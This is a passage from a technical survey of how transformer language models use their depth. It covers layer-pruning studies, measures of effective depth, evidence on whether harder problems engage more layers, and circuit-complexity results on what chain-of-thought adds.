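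They reply that extra layers can help without doing a new kind of work. A deeper model makes finer adjustments to its predictions, which improves them a little, and this could also explain why each further increase in depth helps less. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the regression would look the same if deeper models scored better because they could carry out longer chains of dependent steps. The regression also left out the amount of training data. Developers often train their deeper models on more data, so the apparent benefit of depth may come from better training.

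### Where refinement begins

If later layers mainly refine, there should be a point at which refinement takes over. The *effective depth* of a model is the layer at which, by a stated measure, it passes from building up information to refining its output. Csordás and colleagues mostly located this point by eye. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on it for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, using three measures:

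- *Cosine.* The layer at which the average cosine between the contributions and the running vector turns from negative to positive.
- *Divergence.* The layer at which the logit lens's probabilities come close to the final ones. "Close" here means that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, has fallen below half of its highest value in the stack.
- *Overlap.* The first layer at which the lens's top five tokens share more than 30 percent of their members with the final top five.

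They divide the result by the number of layers to get a ratio. For the base models on GSM8K the ratios are:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

How much of the model's depth seems wasted depends heavily on the measure. In the 32B model, the transition occurs at layer 47 according to the cosine measure, which leaves 17 layers for refinement. The divergence measure leaves 6, and the overlap measure leaves only 4.

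The overlap results are hard to reconcile with refinement. A threshold of 30 percent is only one and a half tokens out of five on average, and the 32B model doesn't reach it until layer 60. If most of the leading tokens at layer 59 still differ from the final ones, there isn't much of an answer to refine. The logit lens may be missing a prediction that the model stores in another format, but in that case we also can't use it to show that the answer is already there.

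Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models have more and more layers that don't help build up information. Their figures support this only loosely. The cosine ratio on GSM8K ranges from 0.43 to 0.73, and the two smallest models have the same number of layers, so comparing them can't show the effect of added depth. The step from 14B to 32B, the two deepest models, adds 16 layers. By the cosine measure, all 16 come before the transition, and 17 layers remain after it in both models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, 20 remain in both. In this comparison, then, the added layers seem to build up information.

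The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B model, the divergence put the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two datasets. Using the same measures, they report no clear increase in effective depth for reasoning models or for harder tasks.

### Removing layers for good

Researchers had been deleting layers outright before Csordás and colleagues published their work, mostly to make models cheaper to run. Men and colleagues chose layers by a score called Block Influence:

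Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output

This score is closely related to the relative contribution. A layer that adds 10 percent to the vector at a right angle turns it by only about 6 degrees, which gives a score of 0.005. Men and colleagues computed each layer's score on a sample of books and deleted the lowest-scoring layers without any further training. Most of the deleted layers were in the middle and later parts of the stack.

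| Model | Layers deleted | General knowledge (MMLU) | Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | Summarising news (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9 of 32 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10 of 40 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives the larger model's MMLU score as 52.2 instead of 54.7.) The MMLU scores barely changed, but the smaller model could no longer write a summary. In a compressed version of the same model, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8 to 41. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so this model had become far worse at predicting text. Its MMLU score was still 43.

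Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers. To delete n layers, they chose the block of n whose output was closest in direction to its input. They then trained the shortened model briefly on ordinary text to repair the mismatch where the block had been. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B and 20 percent in Qwen models, and then fell to chance. After the same training, deleting the deepest layers except the last one worked almost as well.

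Csordás and colleagues cite two other studies that skipped or rearranged layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, except at the beginning and end of the stack. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2025) tested similar changes. If two layers can change places without much harm, neither can depend heavily on the other's output, which fits the view that many layers work independently. However, Csordás and colleagues note that all of these studies found an exception for mathematics.

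Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its score on GSM8K. They suggested that the deeper layers might be needed either for complicated computations such as reasoning or whenever a model writes many tokens before it answers.

Men and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because errors accumulate over a long answer. If removing layers lowered the chance of getting each token right from 99.9 to 99 percent, accuracy on one-token answers would barely change, but the chance of getting 200 tokens in a row right would fall from 82 to 13 percent.

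Gromov and colleagues favour the explanation based on reasoning. When they had the model write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, its scores held up after they removed layers. HellaSwag scores fell at once, although the model only has to choose among given options. But the chain-of-thought test is weak, because writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69 to 43 percent, so damage to that reasoning might not have mattered.

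*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests models on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require only a single-digit output, so errors cannot accumulate. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered accuracy to an average of 29 percent across three model families. The Llama model had scored about 60 percent before the removal. Further training recovered only part of the loss. Removing layers also damaged longer answers. For example, one shortened model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

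Removing layers therefore damages the computation inside a single forward pass, and accumulating errors probably make the damage worse in longer answers. This counts against the idea that the removed layers were only refining probabilities, but it doesn't show that the late layers do the arithmetic. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic suffered most from losing layers near the middle, while removing some deeper layers made little difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, removing deeper layers caused frequent arithmetic errors.

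Retraining has not fully restored the accuracy lost by removing layers so far. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before the removal, and Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4. Mistral reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and much longer retraining might achieve it.

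### Removing layers from reasoning models

Reasoning models should be especially sensitive to missing layers because their chains of thought are long. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually. But its score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong secondary-school students, was close to zero by the time 10 percent of the layers were gone.

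With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B solved 35 percent of the AIME24 problems when it could think for 512 tokens and 45 percent when it could think for 8,192. With two layers removed, it solved 8 percent with the shorter limit and 15 percent with the longer one. These results are averages over three ways of removing layers. The model therefore did worse with 34 of its 36 layers and 8,192 thinking tokens than with 35 layers and 512 tokens.

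The shortened models often got stuck in loops. When Wang and colleagues removed two layers chosen by Block Influence, every AIME24 answer from Qwen3-8B repeated the same passage at least ten times, compared with one in ten answers from the intact model. Fine-tuning on worked solutions almost eliminated the verbatim repetition but did not restore accuracy. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment, skipping a layer did not change the text, so such loops could not have appeared.

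If later layers only refined an existing answer, removing a layer near the end should do less harm than removing one from the middle. Results from Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models are mixed. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, Qwen3-8B solved 93 percent without its second-to-last layer and 88 percent without a layer from just past the middle. s1.1-7B showed the opposite pattern, solving 45 percent without the second-to-last layer and 61 percent without the one from just past the middle. These are the best scores from five training settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap for s1.1-7B is large.

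Which layers look dispensable also depends on the text. When Wang and colleagues computed Block Influence for Qwen3-8B on books, layers 20, 17 and 21 had the lowest scores. On competition mathematics, the lowest-scoring layers were 2, 3 and 1, near the bottom of the stack. The order hardly changed between the two in Llama 3.1 8B. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites similar findings by Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that the pattern of redundant layers in Llama and Qwen models shifted substantially with the objective used to identify them. Redundancy measured on books may therefore be a poor guide to which layers a model needs for a proof.

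## Whether harder problems use more layers

A transformer runs all its layers on every token, but it might depend on more of the later ones when a problem is harder. Curth and colleagues call this *adaptive depth use*. If models work this way, layers that look redundant on average may still be needed for hard problems.

There is good reason to expect harder problems to use more layers, because a longer chain of dependent steps needs more of them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that depth strictly limits how many steps a model can do without writing them out. But the limit doesn't determine how many layers a model uses on problems below it, so a model could spread a two-step problem over as many layers as a ten-step one.

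### Tests that found no effect

Csordás and colleagues condensed their layer-skipping experiment into a single number, the *depth score*:

depth score = Σ (l × e(l)) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by how much later tokens are affected when the layer is skipped. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If the four layers of a small model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, its depth score is 20/10 = 2. If a harder problem raises the importance of the fourth layer from 1 to 5, the score rises to 36/14, or about 2.6.

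"Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" computes the score for each difficulty level of MATH and each hop count of MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with a known number of hops, using 20 random examples per level or hop count. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased. The paper reports the same result for Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models.

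They also looked for signs of step-by-step work within a single problem. A model that calculates one step at a time should stop needing the numbers for the first step at an earlier layer than the numbers for the last. To test this, they used a method they call residual erasure, which replaces the vector at one token with an average vector that carries no information about that token, and checked whether the answer changed. On a basic arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the stack, whichever step they belonged to. The result for a two-hop question was less clear. The Qwen 3 models needed the tokens for more layers, but again for a fixed number.

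Both tests can miss computation at the position that produces the answer. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. In the erasure test, erasing a number no longer affects the answer once its information has reached the final position, even if it still has to be combined with other numbers there.

Hu and colleagues compared three datasets that they rank by difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24. For their two deepest base models, the layer at which refinement takes over was:

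| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Cosine | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| | Divergence | 41 | 41 | 43 |
| | Overlap | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Cosine | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| | Divergence | 61 | 58 | 60 |
| | Overlap | 62 | 60 | 61 |

(Hu and colleagues number layers from 0, so they give 43, 46 and 46 for the 32B model's cosine row.)

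They conclude that difficulty makes no real difference. The cosine measure rises slightly from HellaSwag to AIME24, increasing in seven of the twelve models they tested and staying the same in five, but this is probably because the subject changes from everyday text to mathematics. From GSM8K to AIME24, which are both mathematics but differ greatly in difficulty, the measure rose in three models and fell in four. Hu, in the separate study of settling layers in six open models, also found that the share of parameters above the average settling layer varied by up to 1.8-fold between subject areas.

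### Following a family story through the layers

Curth and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, used family stories to control exactly how many steps each problem takes. One two-hop story says that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then ends with "Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should complete with "daughter". There are 14 possible answers. They wrote 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on them.

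The logit lens, applied at the final position after every layer, showed that family words took up most of the probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers in all the models. In Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

Most of the smaller models showed no such gap, but they also did poorly on stories of every length. If a model is only guessing, there is no reason to expect it to reach its guess in a later layer when the story is longer. The difference between large and small models may therefore reflect which models can do the task.

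A model can also lose a correct answer in its later layers. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on 10-hop stories reached up to 50 percent at intermediate layers but fell to 10 percent at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line like those in fill-in exercises. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model's later training taught it to expect a different prompt format.

The lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not how the model put it together. For that, Curth and colleagues used *causal patching*, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose we change the story so that John is Michael's brother instead of his son. Elizabeth is now Michael's sister. The procedure is:

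1. Run the original story and save the vectors at every layer and position.
2. Run the altered story, but at one layer and one position, insert the vector saved from the original.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer changes from "sister" back to "daughter".

If the answer changes back, the inserted vector carried the information that decides between the two. To measure partial effects, let g be the score of "daughter" minus the score of "sister". Then

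recovery = (g after patching − g in the altered story) / (g in the original story − g in the altered story)

with negative values counted as 0. If g is 4 in the original story, −4 in the altered one and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 75 percent.

Replacing the vector for "brother" with the one for "son" before the first layer makes the two stories identical, so recovery is complete. Recovery falls at higher layers, because information from "brother" has already moved to other positions. At the final position, patching has no effect in the earliest layers and restores the answer completely at the last layer. In the layers where neither patch works well, the information is spread over several positions.

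In longer stories, information about the changed word generally reached other positions at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, except in GPT-2 Large, where it arrived later. Curth and colleagues conclude that models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer.

These results don't fully support that conclusion. If the process both starts and finishes earlier, it may have shifted to earlier layers without using more of them. A longer story also has more words after the changed one, so more positions can draw on the changed word in early layers, whether or not the problem is harder.

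The stories in the main patching test were also easier than you would expect from their hop counts. Every relation was a brother or sister except the one that Curth and colleagues changed to a parent, uncle or aunt. They point out that adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the final answer. A model could therefore do well by finding the one relation that isn't a sibling, which takes about as many steps in a ten-hop story as in a two-hop one. When they repeated the test with more varied relations, information from the changed word still reached other positions earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final position earlier.

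### What fine-tuning changed

The evidence is clearer for models trained on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts all the weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them, here only in the attention sublayers. The researchers replaced the names in the stories with "Person1", "Person2" and so on, so the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom. After either kind of training, models of every size could solve new stories of 2 to 10 hops.

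| | LoRA, attention only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to longer stories become readable later | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Longer stories take more layers to combine | Yes | Yes, and over more of the stack |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 hops | Holds up | Falls |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

When the story was longer, both kinds of fine-tuned model mixed information between positions over a wider range of layers, starting at an earlier layer and finishing at a later one. This is better evidence of adaptive depth use than the earlier start in pretrained models. The fully fine-tuned models used even their first layers for this mixing, while the first layers of the LoRA models still assembled word fragments into words. Both kinds began combining relations as these appeared in the story, before the question.

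*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained on questions with several hops. The models looked up the hops one after another across the layers, and questions with more hops involved more layers.

Csordás and colleagues got a weaker result when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The later layers seemed to become more important, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer, and they call it superficial. However, a model that has to answer immediately can only finish its calculation at those tokens, so adaptive depth use could produce a similar pattern. Residual erasure gives evidence against this interpretation, since it showed no real change in how many layers the model needed the earlier tokens for.

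Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found that the models used more depth for later steps. They judged this by eye from four examples, but the result suggests that the architecture lets transformers adapt how much depth they use and that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage this.

### Whether the fine-tuned models ran out of layers

The fully fine-tuned models did worse on 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models learned to use their whole depth for stories of up to 10 hops, which left no spare capacity for longer ones.

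Looped transformers give this idea some support. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests models that loop a block of four layers. Models trained with varying numbers of loops could solve longer chains of facts with each extra loop, reaching 25 hops after ten loops. Models trained with a fixed number of loops reached at most 14 to 17 hops within ten loops. They had the same depth available, so something about their training must have limited them.

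A shortage of layers doesn't convincingly explain the fine-tuned models' results either. GPT-2 learned 10-hop stories with 12 layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48. A method that fits 10 hops into 12 layers would leave GPT-2 XL dozens to spare, so if GPT-2 XL fails at 11 hops, the cause must be the method it learned. The LoRA models also used more layers to combine longer stories, and they handled 11 to 15 hops.

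An experiment by Csordás and colleagues goes against the idea more directly. Their small standard transformers used more of their layers when trained to predict only the answers to arithmetic problems, and not the text of the questions. On a test with longer problems, these models scored 48 percent, compared with 41 percent for models that also learned to predict the questions. The models that used more of their depth therefore did better on longer problems, although the change in training may have helped in other ways.

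Overfitting, rather than a shortage of layers, could explain the failure. Full fine-tuning trained the models on the same 1,000 stories 20 times and destroyed their general language ability. Models changed this much may have adapted to stories of up to ten sentences in ways that fail on longer ones. The longer stories also came from larger families and contained a higher proportion of siblings. This probably made them easier than their hop counts suggest, so the LoRA models' success on them is less impressive than it looks.

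Comparing models of different depths would be a better test. Curth and colleagues also trained models only on stories of 2 to 5 hops. If these models fail on longer stories because they lack spare layers, how far past 5 hops a model can go should depend on its depth.

Pretrained models seem to have some depth they could use better. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) skipped some layers of pretrained models and repeated others, choosing a different arrangement for each test question. They found arrangements that did better than the full model, even with fewer layers. However, a search over many arrangements will find some that give the right answer by luck, and a model running normally cannot rearrange its layers.

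### Hard tokens and hard problems

Gupta and colleagues argue that models use more depth for more complex work, based on three case studies with the tuned lens.

- *Choosing an option.* On multiple-choice and similar questions, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the stack, and the choice between them came later.
- *Recalling a fact.* When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token reached the top at around layer 27 of 32 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Facts with a one-token answer took about 15 layers.
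- *Predicting ordinary text.* Determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took close to 20 layers.

(These figures record when the model's eventual token first takes the lead, which can be earlier than the settling layer. Gupta and colleagues found similar patterns when they used the last time it takes the lead.)

The researchers supported the first case study with patching. They took the vector from a question about whether a text is positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. This shows that the model settles on a set of options before its last layer, but not that harder questions take more layers.

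None of the case studies compares an easy problem with a hard one. "York" appears in the early layers because it is easy to predict once the model has written "New". The result for determiners is even less informative, because the tuned lens tends to show very common words such as "the" in the early layers anyway.

The first token of a multi-token answer took more layers on average than a one-token answer only when the model recalled the fact correctly.

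The case study on facts and Csordás and colleagues' test of hops both used MQuAKE. In the case study, a token's position within an answer made a difference of up to 15 layers. Csordás and colleagues detected no difference from the number of hops in the question. Although the two studies used different models and measures, the contrast suggests that a token's predictability has a much larger effect than the number of steps in the problem.

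*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) finds that people take longer to read words that a model settles on in later layers, even compared with words that the model's final output makes equally probable. Lepori (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 20 open models in six domains and found that changes from layer to layer help predict how people process the same material. The layer at which a prediction forms therefore seems to reflect a kind of difficulty that people also experience. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) treats late changes in a token's prediction as a measure of thinking effort, but a prediction can also change late because several words fit almost equally well.

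The same ambiguity affects evidence from outside language. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data, finds that predictions settle later on harder tasks. It defines a task's difficulty as

difficulty = 1 − (a − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

where a is the model's accuracy and C is the number of classes it chooses from. A task with two classes and 75 percent accuracy has a difficulty of 0.5. Tasks with low accuracy probably contain many close calls, and a small change in a late layer can reverse a close call. The later settling may therefore come from ambiguous data, without any additional steps of computation.

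An earlier language study, *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), trained small classifiers on the vectors from each layer and found that some tasks became solvable in shallower layers than others. It used these results to label tasks easy or complex, so it can't show that difficulty causes the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Averaging over many tokens can hide an effect. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and on a hard problem 10 of them need 6 more layers. The average rises by only 0.3 layers. Curth and colleagues think this is one reason Hu and colleagues found no effect. They make a similar point about Csordás and colleagues, but the depth score uses the largest effect rather than the average, so a single demanding token in an easy problem can determine the score.

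Hard problems also tend to have longer answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote an average of 558 tokens for MATH problems with one equation and 839 for those with seven or more. If the model divides a hard problem into more steps of about the same size, no single token has to use more layers. So even if layer use doesn't rise with difficulty when a model writes long answers, it could still rise when the model has to answer at once. When the same model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was 45.5 percent on problems with one equation and 15.4 percent on those with seven or more.

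Csordás and colleagues use the difficulty levels of MATH as a stand-in for the number of steps, but a problem can have a high level because it takes an unusual idea rather than many steps. Hops are a more precise measure, but they don't always match the model's steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that entities from later hops tend to become readable in deeper layers. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable (at the last token) in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity (at the subject of the question). Such reversals were more common on questions with more hops.

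Results can depend on the measure, even with the same models and stories. Curth and colleagues also applied Csordás and colleagues' measures of relative contribution and cosine similarity to their family stories. In pretrained models the results were mixed, and at the final position the layers did not contribute more when the story was longer. Where cosine similarity differed between story lengths, it mostly suggested that layers added more new information in short stories. After fine-tuning, it suggested that they added more in longer stories in almost all the models. So these measures can detect adaptive depth use when it is strong, but they show no consistent sign of the weaker effects that Curth and colleagues report in pretrained models.

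Small samples make weak effects harder to judge. If the layer at which an answer forms has a standard deviation of 4 layers across problems, the difference between two difficulty levels with 20 problems each has a margin of error of about ±2.5 layers, so an effect of 2 layers could easily go unnoticed. With 500 problems per level, the margin is ±0.5 layers. Causal patching takes so much compute that Curth and colleagues used at most 30 stories per setting. They patched every position at every layer for each replaced relation, so a 10-hop story of 100 tokens in a 36-layer model requires 10 × 100 × 36 = 36,000 forward passes.

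Model size can't explain the disagreement. Curth and colleagues saw the clearest differences between short and long stories in their larger models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so if size were the cause, Llama 3.1 70B should have shown an effect too. Ability is a more likely explanation, because a model that can't solve a hard problem may not use any extra layers on it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered only about 50 percent of very simple two-hop questions correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Curth and colleagues' patching test included stories whether or not the model answered them correctly, as long as changing the relation changed the answer.

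### An experiment that would decide between them

A decisive experiment would change the number of steps while keeping almost everything else the same. For example, a prompt could list ten sentences such as "Ann points at Bob" in random order, then end with an instruction to start with Ann, move to the next person a given number of times, and name the person reached. Only that number would differ between easy and hard problems. The text would have the same length, each answer would be a single token, and there would be no sibling relations to ignore. Because the starting person and the number come last, the model couldn't do much of the work before reaching them.

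The researchers would need models that do well at every number of steps, and would compare only correct answers given with similar confidence. They would skip each layer at the tokens after the ten sentences and record how much accuracy falls for each number of steps. If models use their depth adaptively, skipping a late layer should reduce accuracy more when there are more steps. If late layers only refine an existing answer, accuracy should fall by about the same amount for one step as for eight.

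It would be best to run this test on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, with several hundred problems per level, and to compute the depth score on the same problems. Curth and colleagues saw answers to short stories emerge earlier than answers to longer ones in the 8B model, while Csordás and colleagues found a flat depth score in both models. If late layers matter more on longer chains but the depth score stays flat, the score is failing to detect the difference. If neither the importance of late layers nor the depth score changes, the earlier answers to short stories probably depend more on how predictable those answers are than on the number of steps.

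## What one forward pass can compute, and what written steps add

Experiments can show how many layers a model uses to follow a chain of pointers, and mathematical proofs can partly establish how many it needs.

### Three ways to follow pointers

In the earlier example, a prompt lists who points at whom, and the model must name the person k steps along from Ann. The simplest method is *one lookup per layer*. At the final position, the first layer finds Ann's sentence and retrieves Bob, the second finds Bob's sentence and retrieves Carol, and so on. An 80-layer model can follow at most 80 pointers this way, and fewer if some lookups take more than one layer.

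*Doubling* is much faster because all positions work at once. For example, suppose Ann points at Bob, Bob at Carol, Carol at Dan and Dan at Eve. In the first layer, Ann's position looks up whom Bob points at and stores Carol, who is two steps from Ann. Carol's position meanwhile stores Eve, two steps from Carol. In the second layer, Ann's position reads Eve from Carol's position and stores her, four steps from Ann. Each layer doubles the reach, so ten layers cover 2^10 = 1,024 steps. For other distances, the model can combine jumps, such as 8 + 4 + 1 for 13 steps.

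The third method is *one lookup per written token*. The model writes "Bob", looks up Bob's sentence in the next pass, writes "Carol", and continues. Each pass does only one lookup, so even a very shallow model can follow the chain for as long as it keeps writing.

| Method | 8 pointers | 1,000 pointers |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup per layer | 8 layers | 1,000 layers |
| Doubling | 3 layers | about 10 layers |
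| One lookup per written token | 8 tokens, a layer or two each | 1,000 tokens, a layer or two each |

The number of steps in a problem therefore doesn't determine how many layers it takes. But doubling requires every position to do part of the work and read results from the others. In a language model, a position can't read from later ones, so Ann's position can't use Bob's sentence if it comes later. Repeating the list solves this problem, because the second copy of Ann's sentence can read the first copy of Bob's. Each further copy allows one more doubling.

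### What a fixed number of layers rules out

If each layer doubles the number of steps a transformer can follow in a chain, ten layers can follow up to 1,024 steps and eleven up to 2,048. Probably no method can handle chains of any length with a fixed number of layers, but this conclusion depends on unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

The argument treats the transformer as a circuit of simple gates. A problem belongs to the class *TC0* if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of gate layers, regardless of the input length n, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n (as n^2, for example, but not 2^n). The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can read any number of inputs.

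Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits with MAJORITY gates and a fixed number of gate layers. Each transformer layer multiplies, adds and compares numbers. Attention adds contributions from every position, so it has more terms to add as the text gets longer, but MAJORITY gates can add any number of terms in a fixed number of gate layers. A longer text therefore makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

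The proof assumes that the model stores each number with a precision of order log n bits, so doubling the length of the text adds only a fixed number of bits. Some limit is necessary because a single number with unlimited precision could encode the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on this. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fixed number of bits, with rounding after every addition, lowers the limit to AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates. On long enough inputs, such a transformer can't determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

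TC0 still includes a lot, such as multiplying and sorting numbers. Most of what it excludes depends on its being smaller than some larger class:

- *Tracking a state.* If TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can simulate every finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. Keeping track of five objects through a long series of swaps is an example.
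- *Finding a path.* If TC0 is smaller than NL, no fixed-depth transformer can always determine whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another.
- *Solving linear equations.* If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, then no fixed-depth transformer can solve every system of linear equations.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

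### How writing lifts the limit

Li and colleagues show what a chain of thought adds by having a transformer simulate a circuit one gate at a time. At each step, attention fetches the two values the next gate needs, the feed-forward sublayer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. The token then enters at the first layer, which in their words resets its depth to 0. A shallow transformer that writes T tokens can therefore simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep. The proof needs only a fixed number of bits per number, but it allows different weights for each input length.

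Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do not use that allowance. They construct a single transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. They instead assume idealised attention, which splits its weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the current one. They also assume that each sublayer can select part of the vector before rescaling it.

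| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | Fixed depth, precision of order log n |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 | As above |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, and more | Idealised attention and modified rescaling |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P | As above |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If the input has a million tokens and the model writes 20 more, each a yes or a no, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can check all these chains in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. With 1,000 such tokens, there are 2^1000 chains, too many for a circuit of reasonable size to check.

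Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, and this alone could explain why they help. Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers. Some models learned to write the intermediate results, while others learned to predict the same results at the input positions, without writing anything first. On three problems thought to need sequential work, including composing permutations, the models that wrote did far better, especially when they had few layers. On the permutation task, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing. The extra depth therefore helped beyond the added training signal. However, Li and colleagues scored the writing models on how well they predicted every token of a correct chain supplied to them, rather than having them write the whole chain themselves.

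### A little more depth

Doubling suggests that transformers could also get past the limit if their number of layers grew slowly with the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that logarithmic growth is enough for two of the problems above. For automata, 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a network of n points, 2⌈log2 n⌉ + 18 layers are enough. A looped transformer can provide this growing depth with a single set of weights, while an ordinary transformer can handle inputs up to a size that depends on its number of layers.

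By these formulas, 32 layers are enough for automata on inputs of 64 tokens and for networks of 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 262,144 tokens and about 2.1 billion points. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 tokens for the automata because it leaves out the rounding.) The network limits account only for depth. The construction works like pointer doubling, but it stores a result for every triple of points, which takes n^3 extra tokens for n points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

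To see whether training finds such methods, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the group A5, made up of 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The models read a series of rearrangements and had to give the combined result after each one. The longest series a model could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers. Making the vectors longer helped far less. By their fitted line, going from 512 to 1,024 numbers per vector in a 6-layer model extends the series from about 23 to about 30 rearrangements.

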